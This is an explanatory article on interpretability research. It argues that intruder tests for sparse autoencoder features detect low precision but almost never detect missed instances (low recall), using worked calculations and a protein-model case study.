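# Why intruder tests check the precision of sparse autoencoder features but not their recall

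## What does an intruder test show its judge?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another model, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. Each part is a *feature*, a unit that switches on for some inputs and stays at zero for the rest. Large SAEs have millions of unlabelled features, so somebody has to work out what each one responds to, and whether it responds to anything coherent.

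The intruder test checks coherence. A judge, either a person or a language model, sees several pieces of text on which a feature fires and one on which it does not, and has to pick the odd one out. If the judge keeps getting it right, the firing examples must have something in common. The test does not check whether the feature fires everywhere else the shared property occurs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

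A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each layer, turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. The single entries in that list, called neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's favoured explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. If that is right, the interpretable units are directions that run across many neurons, and they outnumber the neurons.

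An SAE looks for those directions in two steps. The first step, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a number for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature fires only if $x$ points far enough along the direction $w_i$ to overcome the offset $b_i$. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the features that fired. Each feature adds its own fixed direction $d_i$ (of length one), in proportion to how strongly it fired:

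$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with feature activation and so drives most features to zero on most tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest feature activations on each token and sets the others to zero.

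The number of features in the dictionary is the SAE's *width*, and the average number that fire on an input is its *L0*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. Most SAEs in research are smaller. For *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features, and they give 20 to 200 as the usual range for L0.

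An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations sparsely, not to match human concepts. If leaving a feature inactive on some of the cases where a person would expect it makes the reconstruction sparser, training will favor that. This happens in feature absorption, where a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the general feature's cases.

### Why researchers read features from their strongest inputs

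Researchers usually find out what a feature responds to by running a large body of text through the model, sorting the text by how strongly the feature fired, and reading the top of the list. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with examples from the top 20 inputs. For one feature, the examples are all passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, which makes it easy to label.

Researchers look at a feature's strongest activations partly because there are millions of features, and sorting a list is about all anyone can do for each. The top of the list is also the cleanest part. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked features from 0 (irrelevant to the proposed label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label very well, but weaker ones matched it less closely. The bridge feature fired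 weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. They add that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does, which is a decent reason to start with them.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that descriptions based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to describe those examples crisply and accurately but miss the rest of the feature's firings. Sampling from the whole range of activation strengths sometimes gave descriptions too broad to mean much. Both kinds of sample contain only inputs on which the feature fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that such inputs show what a feature does but not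 what it fails to do.

### Where the test came from

The intruder test is older than SAEs. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, statistical models that find themes in a large collection of documents. A topic model outputs a set of topics, each a probability distribution over words, and a mixture of those topics for each document. Researchers at the time mostly compared topic models by how well they predicted unseen text, and assumed that the topics meant something to people. Chang and colleagues designed one task for each of the two outputs.

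In *word intrusion*, a subject sees six words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has low probability in that topic but high probability in another, so that subjects can't spot it just because it is rare. Most people pick apple from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they guess when shown car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the share of subjects who find the intruder. One topic from a collection of New York Times articles had committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis as its top words, and seven of the eight subjects picked taxis as the intruder even though it belonged to the topic.

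In *topic intrusion*, the subject reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as a list of its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the highest weight in that document, and the fourth, the intruder, is picked at random from the topics with low weight. The subject has to say which one does not belong. Chang and colleagues score an answer as the logarithm of the intruder's weight in the document minus the logarithm of the chosen topic's weight. A subject who finds the intruder scores zero, and one who chooses a heavily weighted topic scores far below zero. An encyclopedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored near the top, while the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored at the bottom.

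Word intrusion checks whether the words in a topic belong together, while topic intrusion checks whether the model assigned the right topics to a document. Topic intrusion can also reveal an omission. If the supposed intruder fits the document well and the subject doesn't pick it out, the model has probably given too little weight to a topic that was there. This happens only occasionally, because the intruder is chosen at random and most topics are unrelated to most documents. The SAE version is based only on word intrusion.

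Chang and colleagues ran both tasks on three kinds of topic model, at 50, 100 and 150 topics, and found that models with better predictive scores often did worse with human judges. SAE research has a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues report that better scores on the standard measures, reconstruction and sparsity, do not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks, so people who want readable features have to test for readability directly.

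### The version for SAE features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion to SAE features. The standard method had been to get a language model to write a one-sentence description of a feature and then to score how well the description predicted the feature's firing. A low score there might mean a muddled feature, or it might just mean a bad sentence. Their test does away with the sentence. A single trial goes like this:

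1. Divide the feature's firings into ten groups by strength (deciles) and choose one decile at random.
2. Take four firing examples, all from that decile.
3. Take one intruder from a pool of texts that activate other features but not this one.
4. Cut every example to 32 tokens.
5. Highlight the tokens on which the feature fires. In the intruder, highlight random tokens, about as many as the firing examples have on average, so that a bare example does not give the answer away.
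6. Show the judge all five as a numbered list and ask for the number of the intruder.

The feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and guessing would score 20%. Using deciles is better than reading only the strongest firings, because weak firings count as much as strong ones. But in each trial the judge sees only four firing examples and one non-firing example, and no step searches for texts that contain what the four have in common.

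Paulo and Belrose ran this test on 56 features from SAEs they had trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, and acted as the judges themselves. Their accuracy was 65% overall and 78% on the highest deciles. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30%, which is not far from guessing, for about one in seven.

They then gave the same features to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores (Pearson correlation 0.84). On a smaller set of 40 features, two humans' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. So a good language model agrees with a person nearly as well as two people agree, though Claude mostly rated features as somewhat less interpretable than the humans did. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse, with 27% accuracy and a correlation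 of 0.64 with the human scores.

The human judges saw only 10 to 20 trials per feature. For a feature whose true accuracy is 65%, ten trials leave a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The comparison between two humans uses only three to five trials per feature. Random noise of this kind tends to lower a correlation, so the agreement between people and language models is probably real and may be stronger than the measured correlation. The score of any one feature is much less reliable. It would also be better to have judges who had not designed the test.

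In one variation of the test, Paulo and Belrose used five examples that all activated the feature, with the intruder drawn from a different activation decile than the other four. When those four came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When the four were weak, it never did better than chance, however strong the intruder was, evidently because weak activations do not resemble one another the way strong ones do.

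Intruder tests have since been used beyond language. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied one to a model that predicts protein structure, where each example is a stretch of protein with some of its amino acids highlighted. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also given the protein's name and up to five database annotations. Over 5,640 trials, it found the intruder 34.3% of the time. A crude rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found it 36.3% of the time, so the judge was probably relying mostly on the highlights and very little on the biology around them. Jedryszek and Crook note that sharing an amino acid is a valid way for examples to be coherent, but passing the test does not show that they share anything subtler. Failures can also mislead, because the score depends on how much the judge is allowed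 to write. On 20 control features with known answers, the same judge scored 0.17 with a limit of 16 output tokens and 0.97 with a limit of 512.

### Precision, recall and two traps in the naming

Suppose that four firing examples all contain words that start with S. "Starts with S" is then a candidate for the feature's *concept*, a property that anyone can identify without looking at the feature. Take a made-up text of 1,000 words, of which 80 start with S, and a feature that fires on 50 words:

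| | Starts with S | Does not start with S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature fires | 48 | 2 |
| Feature silent | 32 | 918 |

*Precision* is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present, here 48 out of 50, or 96%. *Recall* is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires, here 48 out of 80, or 60%. The other 32 occurrences, in the lower left cell, are *missed instances*. Precision depends only on the top row, so a researcher can estimate it by collecting firings and checking them. Recall also depends on the lower left cell, and filling that in requires an independent way of finding S-words.

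Precision and recall both depend on what counts as firing. Many papers count any activation above zero, while Jedryszek and Crook require 60% of the feature's maximum. Raising this threshold can lower recall but never increase it, and it usually increases precision because weak activations are less reliable.

"Specificity" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) define it as the likelihood that the concept is present given that the feature fires, which is precision. In medicine and statistics, it is the share of cases *without* the condition that test negative. For the feature in the table, that would be 918 out of 920, or 99.8%. Because most concepts are rare, a feature can have high medical specificity even when its precision is low. A much worse feature, one that fired on 48 S-words and 48 other words, would have a precision of 50% and a medical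 specificity of almost 95%.

"Sensitivity" is a safer term, since Anthropic and the medical literature both use it to mean recall. Tian and colleagues use it slightly differently, to mean the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its firing examples. They therefore measure the feature against those examples, not against a separately stated concept.

The second trap catches more people, I suspect only because both sides use the same two words correctly.

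Many papers score a written description of a feature by how well it predicts when the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, treat a description as a classifier that should separate texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it does not, and they refer to the description's precision and recall. The description "words that start with S" matches 80 words, and the feature fires on 48 of them, so the description's precision is 60%. The feature fires on 50 words in total, and the description covers 48 of those, so the description's recall is 96%. The counts are the same as before, but the description's precision is the feature's recall, and the description's recall is the feature's precision.

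*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) scores a description by how well it predicts when a neuron fires. Precision is the share of test strings fitting the description that make the neuron fire, and recall is the share of strings making the neuron fire that fit the description. For 300 highly rated descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, the paper reports a mean precision of 0.64 and a mean recall of 0.50. The two measures swap if the question is how well the neuron detects what the description names. On these test sets, the neurons then have a mean precision of 0.50 and a mean recall of 0.64.

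Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Its description is just "stop". They call this good recall and poor precision, because the description covers the feature's firings but also a lot of other text. The two measures swap if the feature is judged as a detector of the word "stop", since it then has high precision and poor recall. The counts alone don't determine whether the description is too broad or the feature too narrow.

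## Why can an intruder test not detect missed instances?

An intruder test takes four examples from the top row of the table of S-words, where the feature fires. If precision is low, some of them will lack the concept, so the set will look like a jumble and the judge will do badly. The intruder comes from the bottom row, where the feature is silent. That row contains the missed instances, but also every input unrelated to the concept. Because most concepts are rare, the intruder is nearly always an unrelated text, whether the feature catches every occurrence of its concept or only a few.

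To put a number on this, suppose that the concept occurs in a share $\pi$ of all inputs and that the feature has precision $P$ and recall $r$. The feature then fires on a share $\pi r / P$ of inputs. If the experimenter picks the intruder at random from the inputs on which the feature is silent, the chance of picking a missed instance is

$$m = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\pi r/P}$$

If the feature does better than firing at random ($P > \pi$), $m$ cannot exceed $\pi$. For a concept that occurs in one text in 500, at most one intruder in 500 is a missed instance, even if the feature misses almost every instance.

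Now let $a_0$ be the judge's accuracy when the intruder is unrelated to the concept, and $a_1$ the accuracy when it is a missed instance. The expected score is

$$(1-m)\,a_0 + m\,a_1 = a_0 - m\,(a_0 - a_1)$$

Missed instances lower the score only through the last term, which $m$ makes tiny.

### Two features with equal precision

Suppose 2,000 of 1,000,000 text windows contain some concept. Feature A fires on all 2,000, feature B fires on only 400 of them, and neither fires anywhere else.

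| | Feature A | Feature B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fires, concept present | 2,000 | 400 |
| Silent, concept present (missed) | 0 | 1,600 |
| Silent, concept absent | 998,000 | 998,000 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the intruder is a missed instance | 0 | 1,600 / 999,600 = 0.16% |
| Expected score | 95.00% | 94.88% |

The last row assumes that the judge gets 95% of ordinary trials right for both features and that every silent window is equally likely to be the intruder. (In the test by Paulo and Belrose, the intruder also has to activate some other feature, but their SAEs keep 32 features active on every token, so this rules out almost no windows.) When the intruder is a missed instance, all five windows contain the concept, so the judge guesses and is right 20% of the time. The gap between the two scores is then 0.0016 × (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage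 points.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of trials per feature needed to detect such a gap, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.9488 \times 0.0512\,\right]}{0.0012^2} \approx 520{,}000$$

Paulo and Belrose ran 50 to 100 trials per feature when a language model was the judge. In 100 trials of feature B, the chance that even one missed instance appears is about 15%.

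The test needs far fewer trials to detect a drop in precision. If a third feature has full recall but a precision of 0.9, all four firing examples contain the concept in only 66% of trials (0.9 to the fourth power). In another 29%, exactly one of them lacks it, so the judge sees two odd ones out and has to choose between them. The score falls to about 78%, and about 60 trials are enough to tell this feature from A, compared with half a million to detect the loss of four fifths of recall.

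The assumed 20% accuracy is probably too low, which makes the test look better at detecting B's problem than it is. Paulo and Belrose highlight random tokens in the intruder, so when the intruder contains a missed instance, the highlights will usually fall on other words, and an attentive judge can notice that. If the judge got 60% of these trials right, the gap would shrink to 0.06 points and the required number of trials would grow to about 2.4 million.

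Missed instances are easier to detect when the concept is common. In the S-word table, 32 of the 950 words on which the feature does not fire are missed instances, or 3.4%. If each word were an example and the judge behaved as above, the feature's score would differ by 2.5 points from that of a feature with the same precision and full recall. Detecting that difference would take about 1,400 trials, which is still more than ten times the usual number.

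### More trials, better judges and more deciles

Running the half million trials would cost about $2,600 per feature, at the roughly half a cent per trial that Jedryszek and Crook paid. The judge would read five windows in each trial, or 2.6 million in all, while the whole collection has only 1 million. Having the judge read every window once and mark those that contain the concept would be cheaper, and would give the recall of both features directly. The trials would also not be independent, because B has only 400 firing windows and each would have to appear about 5,200 times.

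Even a reliable difference of 0.12 points would not show that B has low recall, because a single score depends on three unknowns, $a_0$, $a_1$ and $m$. If A's examples were very slightly easier to recognise than B's, the scores could differ just as much even if neither feature missed any instances. To attribute the difference to low recall, a researcher would have to know that $a_0$ is the same for both features to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and there is no reason to expect any two features to match that closely.

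More accurate judges would help in principle. With 99% accuracy on ordinary trials, the number of trials needed falls to about 100,000. A judge who never failed an ordinary trial would make errors only on missed instances, and 1,250 trials would give an 80% chance of seeing at least one such error. Actual judges are far less accurate; the humans in Paulo and Belrose's study averaged 65%. A more accurate judge might also notice something besides the concept that the four firing examples share and the missed instance lacks, and so correctly pick out the missed instance. That would raise $a_1$ towards $a_0$.

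Sampling from every activation decile doesn't reveal missed instances, because the deciles divide up only the feature's firings and a missed instance has an activation of zero. The most interpretable features in Paulo and Belrose's sample kept accuracies above 75% even in the low deciles, but a feature like B could do the same and still miss four fifths of the instances of its concept.

Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and so distinguish activating from non-activating examples. Their test does not check all of this definition. Someone who read B's examples and decided that B detects the concept would predict 2,000 firings and be wrong about 1,600 of them. But that person's predictions would be correct for 99.84% of all windows, so a random non-activating example would almost never be one of the 1,600 errors.

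### Why a narrower feature can score higher

So far A and B have had the same accuracy on ordinary trials, but B's may be higher. Suppose the concept is mentions of dogs, and B fires only when the dog is a pug. Four passages about pugs have more in common than four passages about dogs of every sort, so the judge should find it easier to see what connects them. If this raises B's accuracy on ordinary trials from 95% to 97%, B's overall accuracy is almost 2 points higher than A's. The gain from having similar examples is about 16 times the loss from missed instances. And if the intruder is a missed instance, such as a passage about a labrador, the judge may well pick it out from among the pugs. The trial then raises B's score, when it should have revealed that B misses other dogs.

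B has an advantage in the test only if the dog passages it misses follow a pattern that a reader can see. If B fired on an arbitrary fifth of dog passages, its examples would be as varied as A's and it would score no better. In either case, choosing features by their intruder scores does not protect a researcher from choosing the narrower one.

### Other scores built on firing examples

The derivation applies to any score that compares examples on which a feature fires with randomly chosen inputs on which it does not fire, not only to tests that show five examples and ask for the odd one out.

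Paulo and Belrose propose example embedding scoring as a less compute-intensive alternative to intruder tests. It replaces the judge with a small model that turns each text into a vector. They take one set of firing texts and one set of non-firing texts, and check whether a further firing text lies closer to the first set and a further non-firing text closer to the second. The score is an AUROC, which here is the chance that the firing text ranks above the non-firing one, and 0.5 means guessing. The non-firing texts are random, so if a feature like B scored 0.70 against unrelated texts, missed instances would lower that score by only about 0.0003.

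*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can predict what activates a unit of an image classifier. In the main version, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least, then chooses which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. With photographs as the reference images, participants were right 92% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The wrong answer always came from the 20 least activating of 50,000 photographs. Activation was measured before the ReLU, so these 20 often had values well below zero, whereas an instance is missed whenever its value is zero or lower. A missed instance could therefore be among the 20, but only if its value were extremely low. Borowski and colleagues deliberately used extremes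 to estimate an upper bound on participants' performance. This suited their purpose of comparing ways to visualise a unit, but it leaves out nearly all the inputs that matter for recall.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same kind of test on 767 units from nine image models. They collected 30 responses per unit, accepted a standard deviation of about 0.1 in each unit's accuracy, and planned the study to detect differences of 10 percentage points between models. The gap between A and B is about 80 times smaller than those 10 points.

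For two of the models, they also made the task harder by taking the two photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, so people who passed the easy version evidently understood only the unit's extremes. This is a useful warning about tests built on the strongest examples, but the harder task doesn't measure recall, because percentiles rank images by the unit's activation and not by whether the concept is present. It would also be hard to use on SAE features, because they fire so rarely. Feature A fires on 0.2% of inputs, so its activation at the 99th percentile is already zero, as it should be.

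The MonoSemanticity score leaves out missed instances altogether. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed it for SAEs trained on image models. A separate image model measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every pair of images, and the score averages these similarities, weighting each pair by the product of the feature's activations $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde a_j$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

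$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde a_i\, \tilde a_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde a_i\, \tilde a_j}$$

If the feature does not activate on an image, every pair containing that image has a weight of zero. The score would therefore be the same whatever B's 1,600 missed instances were. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but the text describes a weighted average, and a feature that rarely fires could not otherwise get the scores near 1 that Pach and colleagues report. Dividing by the number of pairs would penalise low recall, but it would penalise rare concepts just as much.) To validate the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score 79% of the time. Because they too saw only images with high activations, the study could not have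 revealed that the score ignores missed instances.

There is some evidence that narrow features get higher values of this score. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, which arranges features in nested groups, on photographs of plants and animals. Broader features tend to come in the earlier groups, and the average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. In another comparison, SAEs that allowed one active feature per image averaged 0.37, and SAEs that allowed 50 averaged 0.07. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no link between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people understand it. None of these comparisons holds the concept fixed, and a narrow feature may have perfect recall for a narrow concept, so they are only indirect evidence about A and B.

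### Using missed instances as intruders

If missed instances almost never come up by chance, the experimenter could include them on purpose by drawing the intruder from inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. The experimenter would also highlight the concept in the intruder, so that the highlighting doesn't reveal which input is the intruder.

Detecting missed instances requires a way to find the concept without using the feature. For images, people may already have labelled it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern. They point out that the quality and granularity of the labels limit what such a comparison can show. For text, Tian and colleagues have a language model write new passages with the same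 semantic properties as the examples on which the feature fires, then check whether it fires on the new passages too. People confirmed that the passages on which it did not fire resembled the originals. But a model given only passages about pugs will presumably write about pugs, so this method would not find passages about labradors.

A researcher who has a way to find the concept no longer needs the judge. They can run the SAE on 100 of the 2,000 windows that contain the concept and count how often the feature fires. For B, the expected count is 20, and the estimated recall has a standard error of 4 percentage points. This measures recall far better than half a million intruder trials could.

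The repaired test would also be hard to interpret. A judge who cannot find a concept-matched intruder might be looking at a coherent feature with missed instances, or at a feature whose firings have nothing in common. Ordinary intruders are still necessary to tell these apart:

| | Unrelated intruder | Concept-matched intruder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent feature, silences follow no visible pattern | High accuracy | Near chance |
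| Coherent feature for a narrower concept | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Incoherent feature | Near chance | Near chance |

The result also would not measure how much the feature misses. Every matched intruder is by construction a missed instance, so the judge could score at chance both for a feature that misses 5% of its concept's instances and for one that misses 80%. Feature A misses nothing, so it has no matched intruders and the test cannot be run on it.

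Matched intruders can help explain missed instances that a researcher has already found. If the judge reliably separates the labradors from the pugs, the feature is probably following a real distinction, and "dogs" was the wrong name for it. Jedryszek and Crook recommend matched intruders for a related reason, which is to test whether a judge can recognise biological context once all the examples highlight the same amino acid.

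### Why this mattered less for topic models

Word intrusion, the task that Chang and colleagues designed for topic models, has the same limitation in principle. If a topic listed dog, cat, horse, pig and cow but gave "goat" almost no probability, the task would reveal this only if "goat" happened to be the intruder. Few people would have minded, because researchers usually present a topic as a short list of its most probable words, and nobody had claimed that the list contained every animal. The subjects saw most of that list and judged whether it made sense as a list. Anyone who did care about "goat" could look up its probability in the topic.

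The examples in an SAE intruder test, by contrast, are a small sample of what the feature does over a huge range of inputs, and researchers use them to decide what the feature detects. Calling B a "dog feature" is a claim about every passage that mentions a dog, including the 1,600 that the judge almost certainly never saw. Assigning topics to documents with a topic model was a comparable claim, but topic intrusion could occasionally reveal an omission. The SAE test has no counterpart to topic intrusion.

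## Has a real intruder test been shown to ignore missed instances?

The case against the intruder test has so far relied on calculations with invented features. The best evidence about a real test comes from Jedryszek and Crook, who re-examined their own test on Boltz-1, a protein-structure model, to find out what the judge had been responding to. Boltz-1 takes in a protein as a sequence of amino acids. Each position in the sequence is called a residue and holds one of 20 amino acids. The sequence therefore shows every occurrence of a concept like "histidine" (one of the 20), so anyone can calculate a feature's recall by counting.

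For each feature, they identified the amino acid on which it fires most often. *Residue precision* and *residue recall* are the feature's precision and recall as a detector of that amino acid. They found that their test mostly rewarded residue precision and had no step that checked residue recall. Scores did rise with recall, but for a complicated reason.

### How they ran the test

Jedryszek and a larger team had released the SAE, which has 2,048 features, with *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026). It reads activations from the middle of the model's main stack of layers. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 features that fire fairly rarely, then dropped 9 that fired too broadly or in too few proteins, leaving 141. They ran 5,640 trials, between 24 and 54 per feature, and every example was a stretch of 33 residues. A feature passed if the judge, Claude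 Sonnet 4.6, was right in at least half of its trials, and 17 features passed.

Each firing example is centred on the feature's peak, so its middle residue is nearly always highlighted. If the intruder's highlights were random, as they are in the test by Paulo and Belrose, a judge could ignore the protein and pick the example with no highlight in the middle. This would work 80.4% of the time on the Boltz-1 examples. Jedryszek and Crook instead copied the intruder's highlights from another of the feature's own firing examples. A rule based only on highlight positions then scored 20.4%, against 20% for guessing. The number of highlights could still differ a little between examples, and they estimate that this added about 3 points to the judge's accuracy.

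### What the judge responded to

Accuracy rose with residue precision, with a rank correlation of 0.52 over the 136 features that fired often enough to measure. Of the 25 features with a residue precision of at least 50%, 14 passed. Of the other 111, one did. (The remaining two passes came from features with fewer than 20 firings.)

Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the crude rule, which used only the highlighted amino acids and slightly outscored the judge overall. Amino-acid identity was therefore enough to pass those 16, but the judge might have passed them some other way. Better evidence that the judge relied on amino-acid identity comes from 150 trials in which the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the firing examples. The judge's accuracy was 15.3% in those trials and 34.6% in the other trials of the same features. With only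 150 trials, 15.3% is compatible with guessing.

If the concept is the amino acid, most of these 150 intruders were presumably missed instances, because the highlighted residue was the right amino acid but the feature did not activate on it. So missed instances lower the score when they appear, as the sampling argument predicts. But they appeared in only 2.7% of trials, and leaving them out would raise the judge's overall accuracy from 34.3% to 34.8%.

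Rarity only partly explains why missed instances had so little effect. One feature that passed, number 1237, fires only on glutamate, and on just 0.4% of glutamates, or about 50 of the 13,400 in the data. Glutamate makes up nearly 7% of all residues. If glutamates were scattered at random, about nine in ten examples, including those where the feature fires, would contain a glutamate on which it is silent. The judge could see these missed instances, but they were no use for the task. The prompt asks what the *highlighted* residues have in common, and an unhighlighted glutamate doesn't help anyone choose between the five examples. Jedryszek and Crook say in an appendix that nothing in the task checks whether a feature is silent on other residues of its type.

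The features that passed show how much recall can vary when precision is nearly perfect. The last column gives recall with a lower firing threshold, 30% of the feature's maximum activation instead of 60%.

| Feature's amino acid | Rank by intruder accuracy, of 17 | Residue precision | Residue recall | Residue recall, looser threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glycine | 1 | 98% | 9.7% | 52% |
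| Proline | 2 | 100% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Leucine | 3 | 100% | 2.7% | 28% |
| Tryptophan | 4 | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Glutamate | 12 | 100% | 0.4% | 4% |

The leucine feature ranks above the tryptophan feature, though it misses more than 97% of leucines and the tryptophan feature misses almost nothing.

Some of this low recall is an effect of the threshold. The glycine and leucine features respond weakly to many of the occurrences that count as missed, but the glutamate feature doesn't. Jedryszek and Crook classify seven of the 17 features as *graded*, meaning that they fire strongly on their amino acid in some contexts and weakly on much of the rest. The other ten are *context-restricted* and cover at most 18% of their amino acid even at the looser threshold. Lowering the threshold further does not turn them into general detectors of their amino acid. With the threshold at 15% of its maximum,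 a context-restricted glutamine feature fires on half of all glutamines, but only 8% of its firings are on glutamine. The leucine feature also fires on half of all leucines at that level, and 67% of its firings are on leucine.

### Why accuracy still rises with recall

Among the 25 features with high residue precision, the judge's accuracy rises steeply with residue recall (rank correlation 0.77). One might not expect this if the judge had no information about recall.

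The judge cannot be getting most of this effect from checking where the feature does not fire, because the accuracy of the blind rule, which uses only the highlighted amino acids, rises almost as steeply (0.72). Jedryszek and Crook trace much of the effect to weak firings. They calculated residue precision only from strong firings, at 60% of the feature's maximum or more. The trials, however, drew examples from every activation decile and highlighted the residues where the feature fired strongly relative to each example's own peak. Weak examples therefore have highlights too, and for a feature like the glutamine one, many of them fall on other amino acids. Features with high recall tend to fire only on their amino acid even when they fire weakly, so their examples look purer. Among the 25 features, this visible purity has a rank correlation of 0.69 with residue recall.

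So the score mostly reflected precision again, over a wider range of activation strengths. Once purity is held constant, the rule's correlation with recall drops to 0.31, which could easily be noise with 25 features. The judge's correlation drops only to 0.50 (p = 0.01), and Jedryszek and Crook say they can't fully explain what remains. This may be because a feature's average purity only roughly summarizes the particular examples in each trial, so controlling for it doesn't remove its whole effect. Among these 25 features, a higher score was some evidence of higher recall but didn't guarantee it, since the glutamate feature was one of them and passed.

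### Recall of what?

Feature 1817 fires on 17 residues, all histidines. The data contain roughly 4,900 histidines, so its residue recall is about 0.3%. But nine of the 17 are in the HRD motif, a run of histidine, arginine and aspartate in the active site of many kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules). The data contain only 23 such motifs.

| Concept | Occurrences | Occurrences on which 1817 fires | Precision | Recall |
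| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Histidine | about 4,900 | 17 | 100% | 0.3% |
| Histidine in an HRD motif | 23 | 9 | 53% | 39% |

For the narrower concept, the feature's recall is more than a hundred times higher, but its precision is about half as high. In proteins that contain the motif, the feature fires only on the motif's histidine, so it is unlikely to be just a terrible histidine detector. The numbers are small, though. When Jedryszek and Crook removed every protein that had supplied one of the feature's examples, only two firings remained, and neither was in the motif.

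Feature 1817 passed the intruder test, but this doesn't favour either reading. The judge could have recognised the active site of a kinase, especially as it also saw protein names and database annotations. It could also have noticed four highlighted histidines and one highlighted residue that wasn't histidine. Choosing which concept to measure recall against is a separate problem that comes up whenever a feature covers one recognisable part of a broader concept.

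Something similar happens with a feature that fires on 8.1% of cysteines. The cysteines it fires on are 6.9 times as likely as cysteines in general to be at annotated zinc-binding sites. Multiplying the two figures gives a recall of about 56% for annotated zinc-binding cysteines.

Discarding features with low residue recall would be a mistake. Jedryszek and Crook also measured *stability*, which is how closely a feature matches one in each of two other SAEs trained from different random starting points. Among the layer's 98 features with high residue precision, the more stable ones tended to have higher residue recall (rank correlation 0.58). But a cutoff on stability removed the HRD feature and all four of the zinc features they had found.

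### A simulation score can miss it too

Another common way to score a feature is *simulation*. Someone uses a written description of the feature to predict its activation at every position, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Jedryszek and Crook tried predicting 1 on every occurrence of the amino acid the feature activates on most, and 0 everywhere else. This prediction is badly wrong for the context-restricted features, because they are inactive on most of those occurrences.

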